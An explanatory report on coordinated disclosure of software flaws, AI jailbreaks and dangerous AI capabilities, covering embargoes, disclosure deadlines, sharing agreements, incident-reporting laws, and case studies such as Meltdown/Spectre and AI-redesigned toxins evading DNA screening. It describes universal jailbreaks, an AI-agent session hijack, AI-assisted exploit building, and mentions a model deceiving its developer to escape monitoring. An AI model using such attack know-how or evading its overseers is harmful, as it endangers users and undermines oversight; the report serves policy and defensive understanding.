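# When coordinated disclosure of AI vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities breaks down

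## What coordinated disclosure is and how it can break down

Coordinated disclosure is the practice of telling the people who can fix a security flaw before telling anyone else, and telling the public at an agreed later time. In between, the participants keep the finding confidential, a period security researchers call the embargo. The public announcement is delayed because announcing a problem without a defence gives attackers an advantage, as Manion (2018) told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*. Manion was then a technical manager at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a team at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled such cases since 1988.

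Coordinated disclosure developed around ordinary software. It now has to cover flaws in AI systems, flaws in other software that people find using AI models, and evidence that a model can help someone do serious harm. An arrangement that suits one of these can work badly for another.

### One disclosure from start to finish

Suppose a researcher notices that a malformed photograph crashes a free image library that phone makers and browser companies build into their products. With some work, someone sending such a photograph can use the crash to run commands on the recipient's device. The researcher, called the finder, must first decide whom to tell. Finders usually tell the maintainer, the people responsible for the library's code (mostly called the "vendor" in the security literature). She sends them a private report with enough detail to reproduce the crash.

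The maintainer confirms that the flaw is real and decides how urgent it is relative to other work. Someone then has to write the fix, which is awkward for an open-source project because anyone can read the code and watch it change. OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* therefore tells maintainers to set up a way to develop patches in private and to draw up an embargo list of those who will get advance notice.

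Many of those on such a list are distributors, which package the maintainer's software and pass fixes on to users. Manion advises notifying organisations in supply-chain order, starting with the original makers of the flawed component, then the companies that build it into their own products, and in rare cases large cloud services and operators of critical infrastructure. A company whose own policy requires quick publication may hear only shortly before the public disclosure date.

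On the agreed day, the maintainer and the distributors release the fix, and the finder and the maintainer publish an advisory. Users are still exposed until they install the fix, which is why CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists deployment as a separate phase after public awareness. The fix can also take a long time to reach users. Willis (2025), writing for Google's security research team Project Zero, described an "upstream patch gap", in which the maintainer has a fix but downstream companies have not yet put it into their products. Project Zero tries to track this delay, but on its *Reporting Transparency* list for 2026, last updated on 3 November, the date the first user device was protected is "Unknown" for 46 of the 57 closed reports.

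### Coordinators and deadlines

When a finder cannot reach the maintainer, or the same flaw appears in many products, a third party called a coordinator can pass on the report and try to hold everyone to a common disclosure date. CERT/CC is the longest-standing example. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* traces this role to the centre's original 1988 charter, which made it a central point for identifying and correcting vulnerabilities in computer systems. The roles can overlap. According to CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD*, the centre has at various times been finder, reporter, maintainer, deployer and coordinator.

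Manion called disclosure between one finder and one maintainer "largely a solved problem" but considered disclosure involving many maintainers unsolved. He did not think a single global coordinator could handle nearly all of these cases. CERT/CC shares some cases with counterparts in Japan, Finland and the Netherlands.

A coordinator has little power over a maintainer who is simply slow. Deadlines are the usual remedy, and Project Zero popularised the 90-day version. Project Zero (2019) explained that its researchers had spent more than a decade letting maintainers choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months and some never came. (Project Zero reserves the phrase "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" for that older arrangement. CERT/CC's broader usage takes in both.)

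Under the current rule, each report starts a 90-day clock. If the maintainer ships a fix in time, Project Zero waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, an addition that Willis (2021) announced. If no fix arrives, Project Zero publishes the details on day 90. It may instead grant a 14-day grace period if the maintainer commits to shipping a fix within that time. If the fix then arrives within the grace period, Project Zero publishes the details by day 120. For a flaw that attackers are already using, Project Zero's *90+30 policy* shortens the 90 days to seven.

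Project Zero defends publishing unfixed flaws by saying that it seldom has to, and that a typical report covers only one of the flaws a working attack needs, so an attacker skilled enough to supply the rest could usually have managed without the report. By July 2025 the team had published 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a fix available to users. The claim about attackers is the judgement of the team that enforces the deadlines, but the count suggests that most maintainers can meet a deadline when they have one.

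A newer complaint is that 90 days is too long. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports the views of Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. He argues that the window made sense if the finder was probably alone, any other finders would take their time, the maintainer had a comfortable head start, and attackers needed days or weeks to turn a released patch into an attack. He thinks AI tools have made all four assumptions false. His evidence is a few incidents rather than a survey, and Project Zero still allows 90 days, so reports it filed on 30 October 2026 are due on 28 January 2027. A shorter deadline would also be harder to meet. Fix times on the 2026 list range from the same day to 101 days, and six more reports had passed their deadline without a fix.

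### Three kinds of finding

How much an embargo can achieve depends on whether anyone can fix the problem, whom the problem affects, and how much outsiders can learn just from knowing it exists.

An AI-found vulnerability is an ordinary software flaw that someone discovered with an AI model. A patch can fix it, and the people at risk are the users of that software. Experts disagree about how much it helps an attacker to know only that a flaw exists. Since July 2025, Project Zero has announced each report within about a week, naming the product but giving no details of the flaw, because it believes this doesn't materially help attackers. CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* warns that knowing a flaw exists in a certain component is sometimes enough for a determined person to find it. Both can be right, because a hint that names a media server leaves far more code to search than one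 that names a single function. But AI models make vague hints more useful to attackers by making the code easier to search.

An AI vulnerability is a flaw in an AI system or its safeguards. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. Whether developers can fix jailbreaks is disputed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a company can usually fix a jailbreak once it knows of it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Google says such problems need long-term work across disciplines. The disagreement is partly about what counts as fixed, since a developer can block one technique while others still work. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research by one of them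 that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models, using combinations of simple, public techniques.

The same jailbreak can also work on different companies' models. A software bug affects only products that contain the faulty code, whereas a jailbreak is a way of wording or framing a request that exploits tendencies left in the model by training. Developers train on similar text by similar methods, so a prompt that gets past one company's safeguards may get past another's. CERT/CC met an early form of this problem with image classifiers and similar systems. Any classifier trained by gradient descent (the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors) is vulnerable to inputs altered to make it misclassify. CERT/CC could not work out whom to notify, because no single company owned the method. Attackers already assume that jailbreaks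 exist, so they learn little from an announcement that another has been found, but its wording may be all they need.

A dangerous capability finding is evidence that a model can materially help with serious harm, such as a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The developer can't patch such a capability, because defenders want the same skill that lets a model find a hole in a bank's software, and no separate part of the model can be cut out and replaced. The developer can contain it by withholding the model, restricting it to vetted users or adding safeguards, though a jailbreak may defeat the safeguards. Most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers, so there is no ready-made list of distributors to warn. The most valuable part of the finding may be the bare fact that the capability exists, because competitors and hostile groups can learn from it that the capability is possible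 with current methods. The embargo also has no obvious end date, since there is no patch to wait for.

### Five ways to break down

Accidental leaks are the most mundane kind of breakdown. CERT/CC's examples include copying an email to somebody who did not need it and talking too much at a conference. The risk grows with the number of organisations that know about the vulnerability. If each organisation independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it, the embargo fails about 10 per cent of the time with ten organisations and 63 per cent of the time with a hundred. For this reason, CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends shorter embargoes for larger groups.

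Deliberate early release means that a participant knowingly publishes the information, or shares it with an outsider, before the agreed date. It is one form of defection, a participant's knowing departure from the agreed terms. Unwelcome publication is not always defection. CERT/CC regards the embargo as a courtesy to the maintainer unless a contract or law binds the finder, and it considers the finder's implied obligation over once the maintainer has declined to act.

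Rediscovery happens when an outsider finds the same flaw independently. The outsider owes the group nothing, so nobody breaks a promise. CERT/CC considers a second private report usually harmless, but also a reason to hurry, since the flaw is evidently easy to find. Anand reported a bug in an online shop that let anyone check out for zero dollars, and learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. He wondered how many others had found it and not reported it.

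An outsider can also work out a vulnerability from a public patch or a rumour. Project Zero considers a public source-code patch "usually equivalent to a public disclosure", even if nobody has labelled it as a security fix, because attackers study such changes. Anand used a language model to help turn the published patches for React, a widely used web framework, into a working attack in 30 minutes. He says this used to take experienced people days. An open-source maintainer who posts a fix before the distributors are ready has in effect started the public phase.

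In the remaining case, the recipient delays or buries the report, and the finding stays secret too long. A maintainer who deliberately does this is also defecting, although outsiders may struggle to tell defection from overwork. As a rule of thumb, CERT/CC considers a maintainer non-responsive when they have not answered repeated messages for at least two weeks and either an agreed date has passed or, if no date was set, six weeks have passed since their last reply. The finder may then publish or bring in a coordinator.

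Once a flaw becomes public for any reason, CERT/CC considers the embargo moot and wants all participants to be ready to publish whatever advice they have immediately. It does not recommend punishing suspected leakers, though participants may choose not to work with them again.

### Meltdown and Spectre

Real cases mix these causes. Meltdown and Spectre are flaws in processor chips that became public in January 2018. To save time, a modern processor predicts which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in the cache, a small store of fast memory. A hostile program can detect those traces by timing its own memory accesses, and use them to work out passwords or other data it is not allowed to read.

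Horn, the Project Zero researcher who found the flaws, reported them to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June 2017 (Horn, 2018). According to *when Performance Is Pursued Above All* in Communications of the ACM, other teams also found the flaws and joined the embargo. Rediscovery therefore did no damage here. Google extended the 90-day deadline, which would have expired at the end of August, and the parties agreed to disclose the flaws on 9 January 2018.

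The repair needed changes to operating systems, and Linux developers make their changes in public. On 2 January, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) pieced the story together from public sources: Linux patches with the explanatory comments redacted, an email in which an AMD engineer explained why his company's chips did not need the patches, and a blogger's remark that an embargoed bug existed. The Register guessed the mechanism from the word "speculative" in the email.

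Google published the next day, six days before the agreed date. Google's *Today's CPU vulnerability* (2018) gave the existing reports and growing speculation as the reason, while iTnews' *Critical chip flaw affects Intel, AMD and ARM* described Project Zero as having broken an agreed embargo. But the embargo had already failed because people had inferred the flaw from public patches, and CERT/CC advises ending an embargo immediately when that happens.

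Many defenders were unprepared. The US government's own cybersecurity centre became aware of the flaws only on 3 January, according to US-CERT's *Meltdown and Spectre Side-Channel Vulnerability Guidance* (2018). Microsoft ran a programme that gave governments five days' warning of disclosures, but the news came out six days early, before that warning was due. Some of the updates were faulty. One for Windows 7 let any user read the protected memory it should have shielded, and another stopped some AMD machines from starting. Manion blamed the complexity of the chips as well as the short notice, so the early release does not fully explain these problems.

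He still judged the process "reasonably successful", and by 9 January Microsoft had released patches for 41 of the 45 Windows versions it supported. But he thought the companies had tried too hard to prevent a leak and had told too few people. They had not told CERT/CC. Public traces had begun to appear in November 2017, and he thought a long embargo was unlikely to hold in a case of that size anyway. He would have told more people and accepted a higher risk of a leak.

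## The agreements, policies and laws that say who must tell whom

An embargo is usually a private promise, and the consequences of breaking it depend on the document behind it, which may be a signed contract or just a policy on a company's website. Statutes, by contrast, mostly require companies to tell a government about certain events and fine those that don't.

### Sharing among developers

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). The agreement covers flaws in advanced models (such as jailbreaks), threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. It does not seem to cover ordinary software bugs that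 a model finds.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A company that learns of a rival's alarming test result may therefore run the same test on its own model, but presumably may not use the rival's result to build a better product.

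The full agreement is not public, and the Frontier Model Forum has not announced a deadline for passing on a finding or a penalty for leaking one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a member that withholds a jailbreak has broken any promise. The Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks, but gave no numbers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have asked for figures on how much members use the channel. xAI is not a member, though the Forum plans to try sharing with non-member developers.

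The Forum also argues that sharing a finding with other companies should not trigger a duty to report it to a regulator, because such a duty would discourage sharing. This argument is plausible, and it also suits the Forum's members. Without that duty, six competitors could know about a problem before any government does.

### Testing agreements with government institutes

Developers also let government specialists test their models, often before release. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, does this testing. Its predecessor signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements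 in May 2026, and that CAISI had by then renegotiated the earlier partnerships and completed more than 40 evaluations.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Evaluators from other parts of government may take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) does similar work. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes its collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. Google DeepMind added a research memorandum with AISI in December 2025, according to Isaac and Larter's *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (2025). The two governments' institutes can also exchange information, but the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* makes this subject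 to national law and contracts. A developer's contract with one institute could therefore stop that institute from sharing a finding with the other.

These arrangements can get flaws fixed quickly. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf. Under certain conditions, an attacker could take remote control of a session or impersonate the user, and CAISI's demonstration attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. It helped that CAISI and OpenAI were already working together.

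Judging by the published descriptions, the agreements don't oblige anyone to warn other developers whose models may have the same weakness. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in GPT-5.6 Sol, often within hours. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin from the disclosure group disclose.io, pointed out that AISI had privileged access before release while CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and most American defenders did not.

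NIST describes improvements made after testing as voluntary and mentions no penalty for a developer that ignores a finding. By contrast, the US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees, including government testers, to disclose a company's trade secrets without authority. The penalties are up to a year in prison and dismissal.

### The federal clearinghouse

Neither arrangement was built to handle the large number of ordinary software flaws that AI models now find. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 tried to address these flaws. Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse, a body that receives findings, checks them and passes them to the affected parties. The Treasury was to consult CISA, the National Security Agency and others. Companies' participation is voluntary, according to the order's text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced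 Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The White House launched the clearinghouse on 14 July, twelve days late, under the name Gold Eagle. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, it removes duplicate reports, confirms that flaws are real and sends them out through VINCE, a coordination platform run by Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Government and industry engineers then decide what to fix first. The White House would not tell reporters which companies were taking part (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*).

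Gold Eagle's confidentiality terms are also unclear. An expert quoted in American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* compared it with Project Fortress, an existing Treasury programme that assures firms it will not pass their vulnerabilities to regulators. He had seen no such assurance for Gold Eagle. Without that assurance, a bank might reasonably hesitate to report its own weaknesses to a body led by the Treasury.

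The existing legal protection comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits companies' liability for sharing certain cyber information. When Gold Eagle launched, Congress had authorised those protections only through 30 September 2026 (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). A senior official told The Record that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

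Senator Mark Warner thinks a voluntary scheme is too weak. At a hearing the day after Trump signed the order, he told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that it would put the banking system at risk. He also said an earlier draft had been "stronger than strictly voluntary". Bessent replied that only the deadline had changed, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

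Mandatory reporting would bring in more reports, but it would not by itself get more vulnerabilities fixed. Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, a company that runs bug-reporting programmes, argued in July that the shortage is in everything that comes after discovery, and that the clearinghouse could end up working like a committee. Experts interviewed in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, though they saw some value in helping organisations decide what to patch first.

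Section 3 of the order sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before giving other trusted partners access. The government must accept confidentiality and nondisclosure terms. But the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the United States, so a developer whose secrets leaked would have to sue under some other law or contract. The order also bars using Section 3 to create compulsory licensing.

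### OpenAI's open-ended policy and Anthropic's deadlines

When a developer's own model finds a bug in someone else's software, the developer is the finder and must decide how long to wait before making the bug public. OpenAI set no default deadline, explaining in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that it expected its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which might take longer to fix properly.

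Under the current version of OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), OpenAI first reports a flaw privately and normally waits for the maintainer's explicit consent before going public. Broad exceptions let it publish without consent if attackers are exploiting the flaw, if the maintainer is unreachable or not acting diligently, if the law requires it, or if publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users or the public interest. It may also inform CISA or similar bodies without the maintainer's consent.

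Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets a 90-day deadline for reports the company makes before 1 January 2027. For later reports, the default falls to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Flaws under active attack have a seven-day deadline. Maintainers who are making progress can ask for 14 more days, and those who have not answered within 15 days can expect Anthropic to bring in an outside coordinator. Once a patch exists, Anthropic will generally wait another 30 days before publishing full technical details.

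The shorter deadline will be hard to keep. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, about 12 per cent, according to its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Many of the reports were recent, so the eventual share should be higher. But if most maintainers work at close to this pace, Anthropic will have to publish many unfixed flaws or make many exceptions. It does promise to agree on a sustainable pace with a project before sending it large batches.

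In June 2026, VulnCheck, a security company, reported that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day deadline and were still unpublished. Waiting may have been better for users of the affected software, but it also shows that the deadline is a statement of intent, which Anthropic can relax without breaking a contract. OpenAI says this more directly, stating that its policy creates no contract and that nobody should rely on it.

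### Laws that require incident reports

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report.

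The definition of an incident matters more than the deadline for reporting one. An incident means harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or death or injury after someone steals a model or its developer loses control of it. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. A universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone generally doesn't qualify, nor does a laboratory result showing that a model could help build a weapon.

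New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting period to 72 hours and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has adopted a law, starting in 2028, that sets the same 72-hour period, shortens it to 24 hours for imminent danger, and requires annual outside safety audits, as *Policy Pulse* reported.

In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice specifies the deadlines, giving signatories two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's reporting duty still applies to it. Fines under the Act can reach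 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials who receive the reports must protect trade secrets.

Findings about dangerous capabilities reach governments more slowly, through scheduled reports. Large developers in California must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Signatories of the European code give the AI Office a safety report on each covered model around the time they release it. A developer that finds something alarming the day after filing a report may not have to file the next one for weeks.

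The EU has gone further for flaws in ordinary software. Since 11 September 2026, its Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. They must send a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These deadlines apply even if the manufacturer has agreed an embargo with whoever found the flaw. The Act's article on fines, as adopted, does not apply until December 2027.

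### When the law overrides a promise of secrecy

All these reporting duties override private confidentiality agreements, because a company cannot use a contract to avoid a duty set by statute. But the duties bind the company, and do not specify what an employee may do if the company does not report.

SB 53 bars developers from using a contract or policy to stop certain employees from raising concerns with the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a person inside the company with power to act. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or is violating the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the employee who raised the concern.

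This is lawful disclosure, and calling it defection would be misleading even if the employee had signed a confidentiality agreement. But the protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The protection also doesn't cover someone who posts a jailbreak online or sends it to a rival developer, even one whose model has the same flaw.

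New York left whistleblowing out of the RAISE Act. The state's general labour law protects workers who tell a supervisor or a public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act extends to breaches of its own rules, covers contractors and job applicants as well as employees. It also allows public disclosure in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. People who meet its conditions are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement. But the information must concern a breach of the law, and a capability that worries a researcher may not involve one.

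Outside researchers have the least legal protection. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives anyone immunity from trade-secret claims for telling a government official in confidence about a suspected violation of the law. But finding a jailbreak is not evidence of a violation, and the Act does not expressly give immunity from contract claims. It therefore offers little protection to researchers bound by bug-bounty secrecy contracts, which according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave typically have no exception for warning governments or other developers. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but the same narrow definition of an incident applies to their reports.

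### China's reporting rule and the Microsoft leak inquiry

When a government requires early notice of every flaw, a foreign company has to consider who else will learn what it tells its partners. China's rules on network product vulnerabilities, in force since 1 September 2021, require companies that make such products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. Because this duty starts at discovery, unlike the European duty, which starts only when attackers are exploiting a flaw, the state may receive details of an exploitable flaw long before there is a patch.

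Under the rules, finders also generally may not publish a flaw before the maintainer has a fix, and they may not give unpublished details to foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. That exception makes ordinary coordinated disclosure formally legal, but a finder can still be penalised. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used logging component, to the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry then suspended Alibaba Cloud from an information-sharing partnership for six months because the company had not also told the government promptly.

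Microsoft's Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security companies details of flaws shortly before the patches come out, so that they can prepare ways to detect attacks. Members sign a nondisclosure agreement. In May 2025 a researcher demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, at a hacking contest in Berlin. Microsoft released patches on 8 July. Microsoft says attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws as early as 7 July.

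Dustin Childs, whose organisation ran the contest, said that MAPP members had received notices on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July. Bloomberg reported later that month that Microsoft was investigating whether a leak from the programme had tipped off the attackers. Microsoft blamed Chinese groups for many of the attacks. The timing is suspicious but does not prove a leak, because it had been public knowledge since the contest two months earlier that such an attack was possible, and a capable team could have found the flaws independently.

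In August Microsoft cut back access anyway. Members in countries that require them to report vulnerabilities to the government, including China, would no longer receive demonstration attack code. Instead, they would get a general written description at the same time as the patch. This limited the damage a future leak could do without requiring Microsoft to show who, if anyone, was responsible for this one. In 2012 Microsoft had acted against a specific member, expelling the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech from MAPP for breaking its nondisclosure agreement.

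After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US government announced on 25 September 2026 a line of communication between the two countries for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November. The Chinese statement a day later used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The reported terms allow each government to warn the other but do not require it to, and they set no penalty for staying silent.

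### What a breach costs

| Instrument | What goes to whom | Deadline | Confidentiality | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Model flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, among six developers | None published | Members only, nine permitted uses | None published |
| CAISI and AISI testing agreements | Model access for institutes, findings for developers | None published | Terms mostly unpublished | None published for developers; US officials can face prosecution for leaks |
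| Gold Eagle, section 2(d) | Software flaws, to maintainers and operators | None published | No clear assurance at launch | None |
| OpenAI outbound policy | Software flaws, to maintainers | None by default | Private until consent, with exceptions | None |
| Anthropic outbound policy | Software flaws, to maintainers | 90 days; 30 or 45 from January 2027; seven if exploited | Full details usually 30 days after a patch | None |
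| California SB 53 | Critical safety incidents, to the state | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Exempt from public-records law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, to the state | 72 hours | Report goes to a state office | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents, to the AI Office | Without undue delay; two to 15 days under the code | Officials must protect trade secrets | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
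| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Exploited software flaws, to authorities | 24 hours for first warning | Authorities control onward sharing | Fines from December 2027 |
| China's 2021 rules | All flaws in a company's products, to the state | Two days | Limits on publication and foreign sharing | Fines and other administrative penalties |
| Microsoft's MAPP | Flaw details, to security companies | Microsoft decides | Nondisclosure agreement | Reduced access or expulsion |
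| US–China channel | AI incidents, between governments | None reported | None reported | None reported |

A developer just large enough to face California's penalty has $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for one violation is 0.2 per cent of that. For the biggest companies, the share is far smaller. The European maximum is at least fifteen times as large a share of revenue, so a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing incident would have more reason to worry about the European fine.

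Almost all of these fines punish a company for failing to report something to a government. Someone who tells too many people too early usually faces a contract claim or exclusion from the group. Exclusion is a serious threat to a security company that depends on early notices, but little threat to a researcher who was planning to leave. A court can award damages after a jailbreak is published, but that doesn't stop attackers from using it.

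China's limits on publication apply more broadly than any of these agreements because they also cover someone who rediscovers a flaw without having joined an embargo.

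## AI-designed proteins and DNA screening: a disclosure that held

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft found that free AI tools could redesign a toxin so that companies making DNA to order would probably fail to recognise it. Nobody could withdraw this dangerous capability, because the tools were already open source. But the finding also exposed a flaw in the software that checks DNA orders, and the makers of that software fixed it before the public heard about the problem.

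### What the study tested

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Their order largely determines the shape the chain folds into, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. A scientist who wants to make a newly designed protein usually starts by ordering the DNA that encodes it. The synthesis company checks who the customer is and runs the order through screening software, which mostly compares the sequence with those of known toxins and pathogens.

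Design tools weaken this check because they can propose a very different sequence that should still fold into the same shape. Horvitz and Wittmann started with ricin, a well-known toxin, and generated thousands of "paraphrased" versions. Nearly all passed screening at the first companies involved. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* names two companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, while The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) counts four. The higher number may come from the larger study that followed, which covered four screening tools.

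That larger study is Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in Science. It covered 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins under export controls or similar restrictions and ten from viruses. The team included the viral proteins to test whether the method worked beyond toxins, because viral proteins tend to have several functions and tightly constrained structures. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* puts the number of variants at more than 75,000.

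The team predicted each variant's structure by computer, without making any of the proteins, then scored how confident the prediction was and how closely the shape matched the original. Variants that scored well on both were the most likely to still work, so the tools most needed to catch them. Before the update, the tools varied widely in how many of these variants they flagged, and some flagged hardly any. Afterwards they caught almost all of them, according to The Tech. Nobody knows how many of the variants would be toxic.

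### Who knew, and when

On his page about the work, *The Paraphrase Project*, Horvitz dates the first internal report to 27 October 2023. He and Wittmann had been preparing a case study for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. They took the ricin variants directly to the synthesis companies' chief executives and chief scientists, and quietly showed the report to a few trusted contacts, some in government. Horvitz told The Tech that Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, arrived at the workshop holding the paper and said, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

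In a Microsoft Research podcast, Horvitz recalled that a White House biosecurity official had called the result the first "zero day" in AI and biosecurity. In computer security, a zero day is a flaw that defenders don't yet know about. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and modelled the work on a computer emergency response team, the kind of group that gave CERT/CC its name.

Published accounts differ on how long the work that followed took. Wittmann said in the podcast that the major screening platforms had a patch within a week or two. Microsoft has described both ten months of confidential work on patches and a "two-year confidential project". The quick patch dealt with ricin. The group then had to check whether the patches would also catch redesigned versions of other proteins, and improve them where they did not.

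Once it was satisfied, the group told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw, how the patches worked and where to get the updated software. Horvitz thought this was in July 2024. The consortium is an industry body through which competing companies agree on screening practices, and by October 2025 it had more than 40 member companies and organisations in ten countries. A preprint with many details removed came out in December 2024, and Science published the fuller paper on 2 October 2025.

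The embargo therefore hid the flaw from most of the synthesis industry for about nine months and from the public for just over a year. The "two-year" figure includes another ten months when the flaw was public but some of the evidence was still withheld. This is slow compared with the 30 days that Project Zero normally waits after a fix.

### Why nobody broke the embargo

The participants have not mentioned any leak, and no attacker or journalist is known to have found the vulnerability before its public disclosure. However, the participants wrote or supplied most of the public history, and they might have missed a quiet leak.

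Only twelve people at eight organisations signed the Science paper, though some executives and officials also knew about the problem. Jacob Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, asked early on whom the team could safely tell. The team answered that anyone with the skills and tools to repeat the experiment in a few hours was already close enough to the problem to include. If each organisation had a 1 per cent risk of leaking, the chance of a leak would be about 8 per cent with eight organisations and 33 per cent with forty. The team told the forty organisations only when it had a fix to give them, so a leak at that stage would have done less damage.

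The companies compete for customers, but they also had a shared reason to keep quiet, since none of them would benefit if the public learned that DNA companies could be tricked into making toxins. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity policy at Twist and chairs the consortium's board, said in AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) that everyone in the field had "a vested interest" in legitimate use. Keeping quiet also did little harm to their business, because they could go on selling DNA while they improved their screening.

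The patch was unusually easy to distribute because only the DNA companies had to install it for everyone to benefit, whereas an ordinary patch may have to reach millions of users. Tessa Alexanian of the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, pointed out in the podcast that a dangerous design cannot hurt anyone until somebody physically makes it. Screening at that point works whatever tool produced the design, as long as the software can recognise the result.

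However, it works only where someone installs it. A 2024 US framework gave companies an incentive to screen their orders by steering federal research money towards those that did, but the government was already rewriting the framework in October 2025. A laboratory with its own synthesis machine doesn't need to order from anyone. For that case, Diggans pointed to US guidance that encourages equipment makers to check their customers.

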